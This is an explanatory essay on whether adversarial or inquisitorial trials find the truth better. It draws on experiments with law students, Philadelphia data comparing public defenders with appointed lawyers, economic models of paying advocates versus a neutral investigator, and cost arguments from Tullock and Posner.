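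A smaller result suggests that advocates are slightly more candid when they expect a reply, since they passed on somewhat more unfavourable evidence when they believed that the other lawyer was also an advocate. Lind and colleagues suspect that this was a mistake rather than honesty, and that students who were eager to win may have misread some damaging facts as helpful. The students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them also tended to pass on more of the damaging facts. Diamond and Zeisel offer a more practical explanation. Criminal defence lawyers often ask their own client about earlier convictions, because the jury will take it better from them than from the prosecutor. If the students were doing the same, the prospect of an opponent's reply was enough to bring out damaging facts.

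### What advocates do to witnesses

Selecting facts does not change them, but much of the evidence in a real trial comes from witnesses, who talk to a lawyer before they testify. American lawyers often prepare their own witnesses, a practice that is close to a crime in continental Europe. Damaska thought that this preparation did serious damage even when the lawyer behaved ethically. A witness who only partly remembers an event senses what the lawyer hopes to hear and fills the gaps to match, and by the time of the trial the additions feel like memories.

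Two experiments published in 1980 tested whether this happens. Psychology students played the lawyers and the witnesses, with about 50 witnesses in each experiment. The witnesses watched a film of a fight, and then each talked to a different lawyer, who was either neutral or an advocate for a client. They testified a week after watching the film. In both experiments, witnesses who had talked to an advocate slanted their testimony in favour of the advocate's client. However, advocates who scored low on a measure of willingness to manipulate people often got testimony that hurt their client. The slant influenced listeners who knew nothing else about the case, affecting both what they thought had happened and whom they held responsible.

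The researchers expected trained lawyers to have a stronger effect than students, though they warned that real courts may have safeguards that the simulation lacked. The obvious candidate is cross-examination, in which a skilled opponent might show that a witness became more certain after visiting the lawyer's office. But cross-examination can also make an accurate witness look unreliable. Damaska quotes the American judge Marvin Frankel, who compared it to other potent weapons, "equally lethal for heroes and villains".

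An advocate's influence on witnesses' memories is a worse problem for the adversary trial than one-sided selection of facts. An opponent can supply facts that an advocate leaves out, but if the advocate has altered the memory of the only person who saw the fight, the opponent has no unaltered account to put before the judge. The two advocates' effects on their witnesses may cancel out on average, but only if both sides have witnesses. Neutral questioning can also distort memories, though Damaska argues that the danger is smaller when the questioner has no side.

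### Whether the experiments tested real trials

The researchers concluded that the Anglo-American system was superior to the continental one. Diamond and Zeisel object that the systems they compared differ more than the real ones do. European trials also have opposing lawyers, and they, more than the judge, suggest what evidence the court should hear. The lawyers can also question witnesses after the judge has done so, and American judges sometimes ask questions too. Diamond and Zeisel say that the inquisitorial trials in the experiments, meaning those modelled on the continental method, sometimes became "only parodies of the real world". If so, the adversary method did better than a procedure that no country uses, and the best arrangement might lie somewhere between the two.

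Damaska criticised the 1972 experiment for nearly the opposite reason, that it left out the main difference between the systems. In his view, the essential feature of the continental method is that the decider questions the witnesses. A judge who is puzzled by an answer can ask about it at once, while a jury has to hope that one of the lawyers will. In the experiment, the deciders only listened, whether one person or two read out the facts. These students also had no facts to establish. Nobody lied, forgot or contradicted anyone, and the students only had to decide whether 50 statements they took to be true amounted to lawful self-defence. Damaska thought this was closer to hearing the lawyers' closing arguments than to hearing evidence.

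Both criticisms seem right. The researchers removed the opposing lawyers from the inquisitorial trial, although European courts have them, and removed the questioning judge, who is its main feature. Thibaut and Walker repeated some of their work in France, Germany and England, but the results from abroad that Diamond and Zeisel describe concern which procedure students preferred, not which was more accurate.

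Damaska proposed a better test, in which researchers would film a staged crime and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film. Some judges would question the witnesses themselves, while others would listen to two lawyers examine and cross-examine them. The researchers would lead some judges in each group to expect guilt. Every judge would write down what had happened, and the researchers would compare these accounts with the film. The 1980 experiments on witnesses also used a filmed fight, but they compared ways of interviewing witnesses before a trial rather than during it.

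### How much of Fuller's argument the evidence supports

Fuller's premise that someone who investigates alone settles on a theory too soon is plausible. Damaska accepts it and explains why continental judges are especially prone to this. They must read the file before they can ask useful questions, and anyone who has read the file will have formed a theory. He adds that judges usually know about this danger, which reduces it but doesn't remove it, and that much of what psychologists said about it was intuition.

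The North Carolina experiments provide little further evidence for the premise. Nobody in the 1972 experiment investigated anything. In the 1973 experiment, neutral investigators bought about as many facts as advocates did, except when the evidence was against the advocate, and they reported what they found in almost the right proportions. These results give no sign that the neutral investigators had stopped noticing the evidence on one side. That doesn't refute Fuller, because these students reported to a judge and did not have to reach a verdict, and because the facts contained no surprise that would have rewarded a longer search.

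His remedy has more support. Damaska summed up the 1972 result roughly this way: when people already expect guilt and the facts are evenly balanced, hearing each side from a different person makes them less likely to decide as they expected. He considered this finding useful, but it is not an argument for the Anglo-American trial, because European courts also hear closing arguments from both sides.

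## Unequal defence lawyers in Philadelphia murder cases

Fuller's argument depends on each advocate being able to keep one side of the case under consideration until all the evidence is in. The North Carolina students were well matched, since all were first-year law students who bought their facts on the same terms. Real opponents often differ in skill, money and access to witnesses. The case for two advocates seems to require rough equality in these respects, because each is supposed to supply what the other leaves out. If one is inept or overworked, the decider may never hear the facts that the other omits.

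### Ten facts and two advocates

Suppose a hypothetical case contains ten equally important facts, five for each side. The prosecutor finds each of her five with probability 0.8. The defence lawyer has less time and finds each of his with probability 0.4. Both report every helpful fact they find. On average, the decider hears 5 × 0.8 = 4 facts for the prosecution and 5 × 0.4 = 2 for the defence, so an even case looks like a two-to-one case for guilt.

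A decider who takes the facts at face value will usually be misled, because the prosecution presents more facts than the defence in about 86% of such cases and fewer in only about 4%. If seven of the ten facts favoured the defence, the decider would hear, on average, only 2.8 facts for the defence and 2.4 for the prosecution.

A decider who knows both search rates can divide the number of facts each side found by that side's rate: 4/0.8 = 5 and 2/0.4 = 5. This is right on average, but it doesn't tell the decider what the defence lawyer missed, and each defence fact now counts as 2.5. If the defence lawyer by chance finds one fact instead of two, the estimate for his side drops from 5 to 2.5, and if he finds three it rises to 7.5. The standard deviation of the estimated lead, which measures how far it typically falls from the truth, is about 3.0 facts. With two advocates who each find 80%,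 it would be about 1.6.

People may not even correct the average. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) showed some participants the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute, and showed others, called jurors, the arguments for both. Participants then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Those who had seen one side leaned towards it in their predictions, and were more confident but generally less accurate than those who had seen both. The participants were predicting votes rather than establishing the truth, and a missing side is more extreme than a weak one. But a missing side is also easier to notice, so deciders might correct even less for a poor lawyer.

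### One defendant in five

Measuring how much lawyers affect verdicts is hard because lawyers and clients choose each other. A famous lawyer may win often because she is good, or because she turns down hopeless cases. The way Philadelphia's courts assigned lawyers in murder cases unintentionally avoided most of this problem. About 95% of murder defendants there could not afford a lawyer. From April 1993, a court clerk listed these defendants in a log book and assigned every fifth one to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of salaried public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest.

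Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied 3,157 of these defendants, whose cases began between 1994 and 2005. The clerk had assigned 480 to the public defenders and 2,677 to appointed lawyers. The two groups were similar in age, race, neighbourhood and criminal record, as expected if the order of names in the book was random.

Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defenders had once represented a witness in the case. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, public defenders represented only 59% of those first assigned to them, and 16% of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by first assignment, since comparing them by final lawyer would have reintroduced selection bias, and then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2% of those assigned to appointed lawyers received life sentences, against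 19.5% of those assigned to public defenders. The gap is 6.7 percentage points, but the assignment changed the lawyer for only about 44 defendants in 100, so the estimated reduction from having a public defender is 6.7/0.44, or about 15 points.

The table gives their preferred estimates, which also adjust for the defendants' backgrounds and the charges.

| Outcome | Defendants first assigned an appointed lawyer | Estimated effect of a public defender |
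|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

In relative terms, public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, life sentences by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. The result for life sentences is the most reliable, and it also holds when the comparison is limited to defendants in the same case. The result for murder convictions is less reliable. Without the adjustments, the estimate is only 5 percentage points and could be due to chance. The 11-point estimate is statistically significant by the usual test, but Anderson and Heaton note that it would not be under a stricter test that accounts for the number of outcomes they examined.

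### Why the lawyers' results differed

Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 judges and lawyers, and most of the explanations they heard were about preparation. An appointed lawyer received a flat $2,000 to prepare a murder case for trial, or $1,333 if the case ended before trial, and then up to $400 for each day in court. A lawyer could therefore earn as much from five days of trial as from all the preparation, however long it took. Appointed lawyers usually worked alone and needed a judge's permission to hire an investigator or an expert. Public defenders worked in pairs and had staff investigators and their own budget for experts.

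The judges who appointed the private lawyers also had reasons to prefer undemanding ones, since the courts paid for the defence from their own budget and had too many cases. Oh found that prohibiting judges from choosing which lawyer got each case reduced defence lawyers' donations to judges by 21% and conviction rates by 9–13%. Pay and motivation seem to matter as well as talent. In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (2018), Agan, Freedman and Owens found that in one large Texas jurisdiction, court-assigned lawyers got worse results mainly because they had different cases and because the same lawyers did worse when a court assigned them than when a client hired them.

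The public defenders also spent more time with their clients, which helped them persuade some to accept a plea bargain. One appointed lawyer thought time with the client was "highly overrated" and generally took a client's wish for a trial at face value. Anderson and Heaton suggest that public defenders' clients more often avoided murder convictions and life sentences by pleading guilty to lesser charges. If so, much of the effect came from negotiation rather than from argument before a judge or jury. But argument may have contributed too. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty more often, yet about as many were found guilty overall, so those who went to trial must have been convicted less often. Their lawyers either chose better cases to try or argued them better.

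Later studies found effects in less serious cases, though these were usually smaller. Shem-Tov compared codefendants in San Francisco, who need separate lawyers to avoid conflicts of interest. They faced much the same witnesses and police work, and the public defender was assigned to one of them almost at random. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%. Few of the codefendants went to prison, so California Policy Lab's *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?* puts the difference at only 1.8 percentage points, and the difference in convictions at 3.8 points.

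*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) compares 180 private lawyers in Travis County, Texas, where the county assigned lawyers to minor criminal cases by working through a list of names. The study covers 20,895 charges and rates each lawyer by how often their other cases were dismissed. On average, 53% of charges were dismissed. Having a lawyer near the top of the ranking (the 90th percentile) rather than near the bottom (the 10th) raised the chance of dismissal by about 6 percentage points. A better lawyer made about twice as much difference to Black defendants as to white ones, and this racial difference came mainly from cases in which the law was more ambiguous.

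### Whether better lawyers made the verdicts more accurate

The Philadelphia rotation makes it likely that murderers were about equally common in both groups. If conviction rates differed, some verdicts depended on the lawyer. Taken at face value, the 11-point estimate means that at least 11 in every 100 defendants would be convicted of murder with an appointed lawyer but not with a public defender. The conviction rates would be the same whether those 11 were innocent of murder, guilty, or a mix. If all 11 were innocent, the public defenders prevented 11 mistakes, and if all were guilty, they caused 11. If 4 were innocent and 7 guilty, they prevented 4 and caused 7.

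The estimate implies that the courts made mistakes. Each of the 11 defendants either committed murder or did not, so one of the two possible outcomes would have been wrong. The error rates under the two kinds of lawyer must therefore add up to at least 11%, so at least one of them is 5.5% or higher. This holds whichever defendants were guilty, but it is only as reliable as the 11-point estimate.

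The best reason to think the public defenders' results were more accurate is that a jury can't consider evidence that nobody looked for. Anderson and Heaton reviewed forty death-penalty cases in which courts had ruled that appointed Philadelphia lawyers were ineffective. One lawyer had never met his client before the trial and remembered only one phone call of less than half an hour. But these cases weren't typical, since courts had already found that the lawyers failed. Much of the missing evidence also concerned the defendant's mental health or background, which was relevant to the sentence but not to guilt. Whether a sentence is too long is partly a moral question, so a shorter one isn't necessarily more accurate.

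A stronger test needs some independent evidence of the right answer. Cornwell used records of 314 felony jury trials that include the judge's own evaluation as well as the jury's verdict. Frequent disagreement between judge and jury under one kind of lawyer would be a warning sign, although the judge heard the same lawyers and could have been misled too. Bail hearings offer another test, because later events give some indication of whether release was wise. A RAND study described by ScienceBlog found that 40.8% of people with a public defender at their bail hearing were in jail immediately afterwards, compared with 45.4% of those without one. However, rearrests for theft rose in the short term. The researchers estimate that the trade-off is worthwhile for most places unless one theft does at least 8.5 times as much harm as a day in detention.

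### Whether parity is necessary

The best argument that parity is necessary is that deciders cannot correct for an imbalance they cannot see. The decider in the ten-fact example needed to know both search rates, but the usual signs of a lawyer's quality are poor guides to those rates. In Travis County, the better lawyers tended to have less experience and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Race, experience and law school together explained only about 8% of the variation in lawyers' results. A judge may learn over the years which lawyers are careless, but jurors usually see a lawyer in only one case.

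The best counterargument is that a decision-maker may reach the right answer without correcting for bias or selective evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a civil case in which each side pays to produce evidence and presents only some of it. The jury starts out biased and naively treats the evidence presented as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

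The side that has the truth can find helpful facts more easily. If two thirds of the available facts favour the plaintiff, the plaintiff has to examine 1.5 facts on average to find a helpful one, and the defendant has to examine 3. If each side can examine 30 facts, they find 20 and 10 helpful ones, and the jury hears the correct two-to-one split. But if the plaintiff can examine only 15, each side finds 10 and the case looks even. So in this calculation, a naive jury gets an accurate picture only when the two sides search equally hard.

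Equal skill between the lawyers matters less when one fact settles the case. A bad lawyer who produces a film of his client in another city at the time of the murder will probably beat a brilliant prosecutor. The burden of proof also helps a weak defence, since the prosecution must do more than present the stronger case. But it helps a defendant with an excellent lawyer just as much, so it can't remove the difference between having a good lawyer and a bad one.

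### Whether parity is enough

Equally matched lawyers may both be poor. If each finds only 40% of the facts in the ten-fact example, the decider hears two for each side on average, and the case correctly looks even. But the standard deviation of the corrected lead rises to about 3.9 facts, compared with 3.0 for the unequal pair, so a decider who knows the search rates would rather hear one good lawyer and one poor one than two poor ones.

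Parity has an advantage even when both advocates are poor, because their errors don't consistently favour either side. This matters when the decider takes the facts at face value. In an even case with two poor advocates, the decider hears an average of two facts from each side. If a good prosecutor replaces the poor one, the decider hears an average of four facts from the prosecution and two from the defence, and is worse off despite having more evidence. Holding back the stronger side, as some researchers do when AI systems debate, avoids this bias but loses some of the evidence.

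Strengthening the weaker side avoids that drawback. Anderson and Heaton suggest requiring prosecutors to disclose more of their evidence before trial, so that the result depends less on the individual defence lawyer. Suppose that in the ten-fact example the prosecutor also finds half of the facts that favour the defence and has to hand them over. The defence then misses a favourable fact only if neither lawyer finds it, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. On average, the decider hears 4 facts for the prosecution and 3.5 for the defence, even though the defence lawyer is no better than before.

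## Paying two advocates or one neutral investigator

A decider can weigh only the facts someone has found and chosen to report. Disclosure rules can require an advocate to hand over evidence, but they can't make anyone look for it. Economists have studied what happens when people search for evidence only if the reward justifies the effort and report it only if it helps them.

### Learning from someone with a stake

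Suppose a surveyor has given a house a score from 1 to 10. The seller can show the report to a buyer or keep it to herself, but she can't alter it. A seller with a 10 will show it. A buyer who sees no report can therefore rule out a 10, so a seller with a 9 does better by showing hers than by letting the buyer suspect a lower score. The same reasoning applies to a seller with an 8, and so on down the scale. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to show the report, so a buyer who sees no report concludes that the score is 1. Because he assumes the worst when he sees no report, the buyer learns the true score from just one person, even though she would have liked to mislead him.

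Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and about what the parties want. These conditions are demanding. For example, a buyer would have to know that a survey exists, what it measures and which result the seller would prefer to hide.

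If a buyer is unsure whether the seller has a survey, he can no longer be certain what the seller's silence means. Suppose that 50 of 100 houses are damp and that 80% of sellers in each group have a survey. The 40 sellers whose surveys report a dry house show them. The other 60 show nothing: 40 with a survey that reports damp, 10 with a damp house and no survey, and 10 with a dry house and no survey. A sceptical buyer is right to think that a silent seller's house is probably damp, but he is wrong about one in six of these houses. A naive buyer, who draws no conclusion from silence, still thinks the chances are even.

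A second party can tell the naive buyer what he fails to infer. If the owner of a rival house has copies of all the surveys, he will show the buyer any that report damp, so the buyer learns the truth whenever a survey exists. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for a lack of sophistication in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In general, though, competition is not enough for a decider who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

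Competition doesn't reveal a fact that all the parties want to hide. If every garden in a street floods in winter, two competing house sellers there won't mention it, and adding more sellers from the street won't change that. Another party adds information only if they gain by revealing what the others hide and have the evidence to do it. Even parties who want opposite verdicts may want to hide the same fact. For example, two drug companies in a patent dispute may both prefer not to mention a side effect that their products share.

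This also depends on the buyer being able to trust the survey once he sees it. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson ran an experiment in which several people sent messages to a receiver who couldn't verify them. Receivers usually learned only part of the truth, although in theory they could have worked out all of it by comparing the messages. The senders exaggerated, and receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret the messages.

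### Why one investigator stops early

The seller already had her survey, but in many disputes somebody has to be paid to look for evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave an economic reason for hiring two people with opposite goals rather than one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model in *Advocates*.

A decider can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. For example, a city might raise a speed limit (A), lower it (B) or leave it alone. There may be a good reason for A, for B, for both or for neither. A search for evidence on one side costs K and succeeds with probability x. The decider chooses A if the searches find evidence only for A, and B if they find evidence only for B. She keeps the status quo if they find no evidence, or if they find evidence for both, because the two cancel out.

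The decision-maker would like to pay for effort or for good evidence. In the model, such a contract is unenforceable because no outsider could confirm how hard someone had worked or how good the evidence was. Anyone can see which decision she made, so she has to base the pay on that.

Let x be 0.3 and K be 1, and suppose that one investigator receives a payment whenever the status quo changes.

1. If he makes one search, the status quo changes with probability 0.3.
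2. If he makes both, it changes when exactly one of them succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
3. The second search therefore adds only 0.12 to his chance of being paid, because it may turn up evidence that cancels what he already has.
4. For those 0.12 to be worth a cost of 1, the payment must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.33.
5. He then expects to earn 0.42 × 8.33 = 3.5 for work that costs him 2.

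Suppose the decider instead hires two advocates, one paid only if the decision is A and the other only if it is B. The advocate for A wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Searching costs her 1, so a payment of 1/0.21, or about 4.76, is just enough to make her search. The same is true of her opponent. Each advocate expects to earn 1, so the decider expects to pay 2 for the same evidence instead of 3.5.

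In general, each advocate needs K/[x(1 − x)] and the single investigator needs K/[x(1 − 2x)]. The table shows how the difference grows as evidence becomes easier to find, with K still equal to 1.

| Chance that a search succeeds (x) | Single investigator's payment per change | His expected total pay | Each advocate's payment for winning | Two advocates' expected total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.50 | 2.25 | 11.11 | 2 |
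| 0.3 | 8.33 | 3.50 | 4.76 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12.50 | 6.00 | 4.17 | 2 |
| 0.5 | No payment is enough | – | 4.00 | 2 |

When evidence is rare, the two sides' evidence seldom conflicts, and a single investigator costs only a little more than two advocates. At x = 0.5, the status quo changes half the time whether the investigator searches once or twice, so he has no reason to search again. Above 0.5, a second search lowers his chance of being paid.

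These figures favor the single investigator because they assume that he commits to both searches before seeing any result. In practice he would see the first result before deciding whether to continue. If the first search found something, he would continue only if the status quo paid him more than a change, since a second success would restore the status quo. If it found nothing, he would continue only if a change paid him more than the status quo. No pay scheme can meet both conditions if he earns the same amount for either new policy. Paying more for one policy doesn't help, because he would then skip the search for the other.

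### How far the result depends on the way people are paid

The argument would fail if the decider could pay for evidence directly. At 3.33 for each piece, a single investigator would expect to earn 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 from each search, whatever the other search found. He would make both searches, for a total expected pay of 2, the same as for two advocates. However, *Partisan Advocates* examines contracts in which pay depends on both the information provided and the decision, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when they argue for opposite sides.

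People may also search without being paid for results, as the students who acted as neutral investigators in North Carolina did. They may have been curious or just following instructions. The model does not include such motives, so it probably describes long and tedious investigations better than an hour in a laboratory.

Most trials have no option between conviction and acquittal, but the problem remains. An investigator who earns more when the court convicts has no reason to look for evidence of innocence, and one who earns more when it acquits has no reason to look for evidence of guilt. A court could save money by having the prosecution search first. If it finds nothing, the defendant goes free and the defence doesn't need to search. With x = 0.3 and K = 1, the expected cost of the searches falls from 2 to 1.3. Beniers and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Rotemberg and Saloner's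 model of a company. A firm that leans towards expanding its existing production asks the sales department for evidence in favour of a new product, and asks the production department for a reply only if the sales department finds some.

The basic model also assumes that nobody can hide or forge evidence. If a single investigator can hide it, he becomes less reliable as well as more expensive. When he finds evidence for both policies, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, he can suppress one piece and collect the payment due for a change in policy. Two advocates couldn't do this, because each would hold the evidence the other wanted to suppress. Advocates do harm when they find and hide evidence that would help the other side and that the other side has missed. A defence lawyer who finds the murder weapon in his client's garage has a reason to keep quiet, while a neutral investigator on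 a fixed salary would not. An opponent is also a weak safeguard against forgery if she can't examine the original.

### When the searches take time

In the model, two advocates are paid no more than the cost of their work because each searches only once, at the same time as the other. Beniers and colleagues show that this changes if there are two rounds of searching and each advocate learns after the first round what the other has found.

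Suppose that a good reason for A exists with probability 0.5, and that a search finds it with probability 0.6 if it exists, so x = 0.3 in the first round, as before. If an advocate's first search finds nothing, the probability that the reason exists falls to about 0.29, and a second search succeeds with a probability of only about 0.17. The second search is worthwhile only for a larger reward, but the advocate also collects that larger reward if she succeeds in the first round, when success is more likely.

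A second problem is that once an advocate's opponent has found evidence, the most she can achieve is to restore the status quo. She will keep searching only if the decider pays her when the status quo stands, and with these numbers that payment has to be about 5.83. But the decision may well end at the status quo even if she does nothing, so she has a chance of being paid for no work. To keep her searching when neither side has found anything, the decider must pay twice as much, about 11.67, for a win. Each advocate then expects to earn 5.83 for searches that cost her 1.7 on average. If the advocates reported only at the end of both rounds, each would expect to earn only 0.75 more than her costs.

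Beniers and colleagues propose that the two sides take turns. The advocate for A searches first, and the decider then sets the other advocate's pay according to the result. If the first search finds evidence for A, the advocate for B earns 3.33 for restoring the status quo. If it finds none, she earns 3.33 for winning. Either way, her expected pay equals the cost of her search. They give the example of government budgets, where a spending ministry first makes the case for more money and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut it. Taking turns either slows the decision or produces less evidence, because each side searches in only one of the two rounds. The two sides in a trial also take turns, usually with the prosecution first, but lawyers don't normally renegotiate their pay between turns.

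### What silence means when both sides are talking

The economist Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argued that hearing two opposed parties has an advantage over having an arbitrator investigate alone when neither side proves its case and the arbitrator must still decide. In his model the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. Hearing the parties is still strictly better, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one of them and learn something if that party fails to meet it.

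In a simple example, a customer claims that a builder used cheaper materials than agreed, and such claims are true half the time. The builder keeps his receipts, so he can prove his case with probability 0.8 when he is right, but the customer can prove hers with probability only 0.4 when she is right. Neither will produce evidence that helps the other.

In 100 such disputes, the builder is right in 50 and proves it in 40, while the customer is right in 50 and proves it in 20. Nobody proves anything in the other 40 disputes, and the customer is right in 30 of them. An arbitrator who puts the burden of proof on the builder will decide all 40 for the customer, so he will get 10 wrong and 90 of the 100 right. An arbitrator who investigates the disputes himself discovers the truth in 60 of them on average. He has to guess the other 40 and gets about half of those right, for a total of about 80.

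The advantage in this example comes from the parties' unequal ability to prove a true case. If the builder and the customer could each do so with probability 0.6, their silence would be no evidence of who was right, and the arbitrator would again get about 80 disputes right. A decider who takes the evidence at face value is safer with equal parties, but one who understands what silence means can do better with unequal parties, provided he knows which is better informed. If the arbitrator mistakenly put the burden of proof on the customer, he would get only 70 disputes right, fewer than if he investigated for himself.

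The 1997 working-paper version of Shin's article reports that improving one party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's does not. In the example, likewise, raising the customer's chance of proving a true case from 0.4 to 0.8 does not change the number of correct decisions, but raising it from 0.8 to 1 removes every remaining mistake, because her silence would then prove that the builder was in the right. Equal increases in the arbitrator's own chance of discovering the truth each add the same number of correct decisions.

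The prosecution in a criminal trial can usually call on the police to find evidence, so its failure to prove guilt is stronger evidence of innocence than a defendant's failure to prove innocence is of guilt. This is a reason, apart from fairness, for making the prosecution prove its case.

Shin assumes that the parties and the arbitrator are equally well informed on average. More often the parties know more, but the investigator has the advantage of being neutral. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models this trade-off. In its adversarial procedure, the decision rests on the most favourable piece of evidence each party produces. In its inquisitorial procedure, an idealised neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither procedure is always better.

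The midpoint between the two most extreme estimates can be more accurate than the average of all of them. Suppose ten experts value a damaged ship. The court could average their valuations or take the midpoint between the highest and the lowest, which are the two that the parties would choose. If the valuations are spread evenly over a range of $100,000 centred on the true value, the average is typically off by about $9,100 and the midpoint by about $6,200. If they instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000, the average is typically off by about $6,300 and the midpoint by about $8,600. To choose between the procedures, a court needs some idea of how the experts' errors are distributed, which it seldom has.

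### Which procedure uncovered hidden facts

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues compared the two procedures in a laboratory experiment, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). The disputes in the experiment had a right answer, unlike the North Carolina tavern brawl case. One party, called Mr. Right, deserved to win against the other, called Mr. Wrong. A third participant decided between them as referee.

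In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled which facts came out and how, and the referee did nothing until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with a stake in the result. The researchers also varied what the parties knew. In one condition, only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that discredited him. In the other, Mr. Right had a clue about it.

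The inquisitorial procedure uncovered the fact more often and led to more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew it, but the adversarial procedure did better on both counts when Mr. Right had a clue. This is probably because Mr. Right had an incentive to expose his opponent but, without a clue, didn't know what to ask about. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the clue was useless unless the referee happened to ask the right question. These results fit the survey example, in which a rival seller helps the buyer only if the rival has seen the survey.

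Many of the rules surrounding a trial give Mr. Right his clue. In American civil cases, for instance, each side can question the other's witnesses before trial and request documents it suspects exist. How the procedures compare may therefore depend as much on these rules as on who asks the questions in court.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) looked separately at the cases in which the decisive fact never came out. The inquisitorial procedure was more accurate in these cases, although Shin's argument implies that the adversarial procedure should do better because the referee can interpret the parties' silence. Perhaps the referees didn't draw the inferences that Shin's model assumes, or couldn't tell which party was better informed. Or perhaps referees who had asked the questions themselves learned something from evasive answers, as Damaska would have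 predicted.

Block and Parker also tested Dewatripont and Tirole's idea that an adversarial procedure leads to more moderate decisions. Adversarial referees were indeed more likely to divide the disputed sum equally. In this experiment, an equal split gave Mr. Wrong half of the money he should have lost, though a compromise may be right in a speed-limit dispute, where both sides can have good reasons.

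In a later experiment, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) found that competition between two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth, and that jurors' decisions improved. Vespa and Wilson's experiment also had several senders, but they kept exaggerating, so the number of speakers can't be what makes them honest. What a speaker stands to lose by exaggerating probably matters more.

### Whether the extra evidence is worth the money

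Two advocates may uncover more than one investigator would, but still cost more than the improvement is worth. The economist Gordon Tullock thought two advocates were both more expensive and less accurate. Zywicki reports his calculation in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Tullock supposed that in an American trial each side supplies 45% of the resources and the government supplies 10%. Only the government and the side that deserves to win work towards the right result, so 55% of the resources are spent pursuing it and 45% opposing it. In a European trial, he supposed, the government might supply 90% and each side 5%, so 95% would be spent pursuing the right result.

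Tullock made these percentages up for the sake of argument, and he admitted that his confidence in European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics. His calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on the wrong side misleads the court as much as a dollar spent on the right side informs it. Froeb and Kobayashi's model gives a reason to doubt this, since the side with the truth finds helpful facts more easily. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, both sides can have evidence that the decider needs, so the losing side's evidence isn't always misleading.

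He also argued, optimistically, that a judge who runs the inquiry will avoid calling witnesses who add nothing, because the judge has to sit through their testimony. But the same tedium gives the judge a reason to stop while there is still something to find, and somebody else suffers if he makes a mistake. The American judge and economist Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, points out that judges have little incentive to work hard at finding the facts, because it is hard to tell whether they have done it well. Trial lawyers have a stronger incentive because they earn more when they win.

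Tullock's other complaint, that litigation is an arms race, is harder to answer. In Posner's simple version, one party spends a sum on evidence that raises its chance of winning by 1%, and the other spends the same sum to bring it back down, so together they spend twice the sum without changing the odds. Posner thinks this is somewhat unrealistic, because a party who foresees the reply has no reason to make the first move, and both gain by agreeing to leave the evidence out. However, each would gain more by submitting its own evidence while the other held back. The agreement works only because courts normally enforce it, and it requires two opponents who are still willing to bargain.

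Spending that cancels out in this way may still be useful. Posner notes that if both sides cut their spending in proportion, the expected result stays the same, but the tribunal has less information and the actual result may vary more around the expected one. The same thing happened in the ten-fact example when both lawyers were poor.

Posner suggests judging any procedure by the sum of two costs, the cost of its mistakes and the cost of avoiding them. If courts decide one case in ten wrongly and the average case is worth $100,000, mistakes cost about $10,000 a case. If a second advocate cost another $4,000 and reduced the rate of mistakes to 7%, that would save only $3,000 a case. In cases worth $200,000 it would save $6,000, so the second advocate would be worth paying for. By this reasoning, a parking ticket is too small to justify two lawyers. Posner concludes that the American law of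 evidence is fairly efficient and that the adversary system may be no worse than the continental one, but he had no measurements of how often either system makes mistakes.

How much the two sides spend trying to outdo each other is easier to measure. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* models two litigants who each choose how much effort to put into winning, in systems ranging from fully adversarial to fully inquisitorial. A later experiment turned this kind of model into a game for 234 students from two Swiss universities. One student played a doctor and another a patient who claimed 100 units in damages, and both chose how much to spend. The party in the right also got a head start, representing the judge's own investigation, of 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one. The party with the higher total won.

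When the students could not settle out of court, each spent an average of 53.1 units in the adversarial version and 40.6 in the inquisitorial version. The model predicts that each would spend 40 and 15 units, respectively. Tullock predicted that litigants would spend about as much as is at stake, and two adversarial litigants together spent slightly more than that, about 106 units in a dispute over 100. The adversarial procedure increased the waste, but the students wasted a good deal under both procedures.

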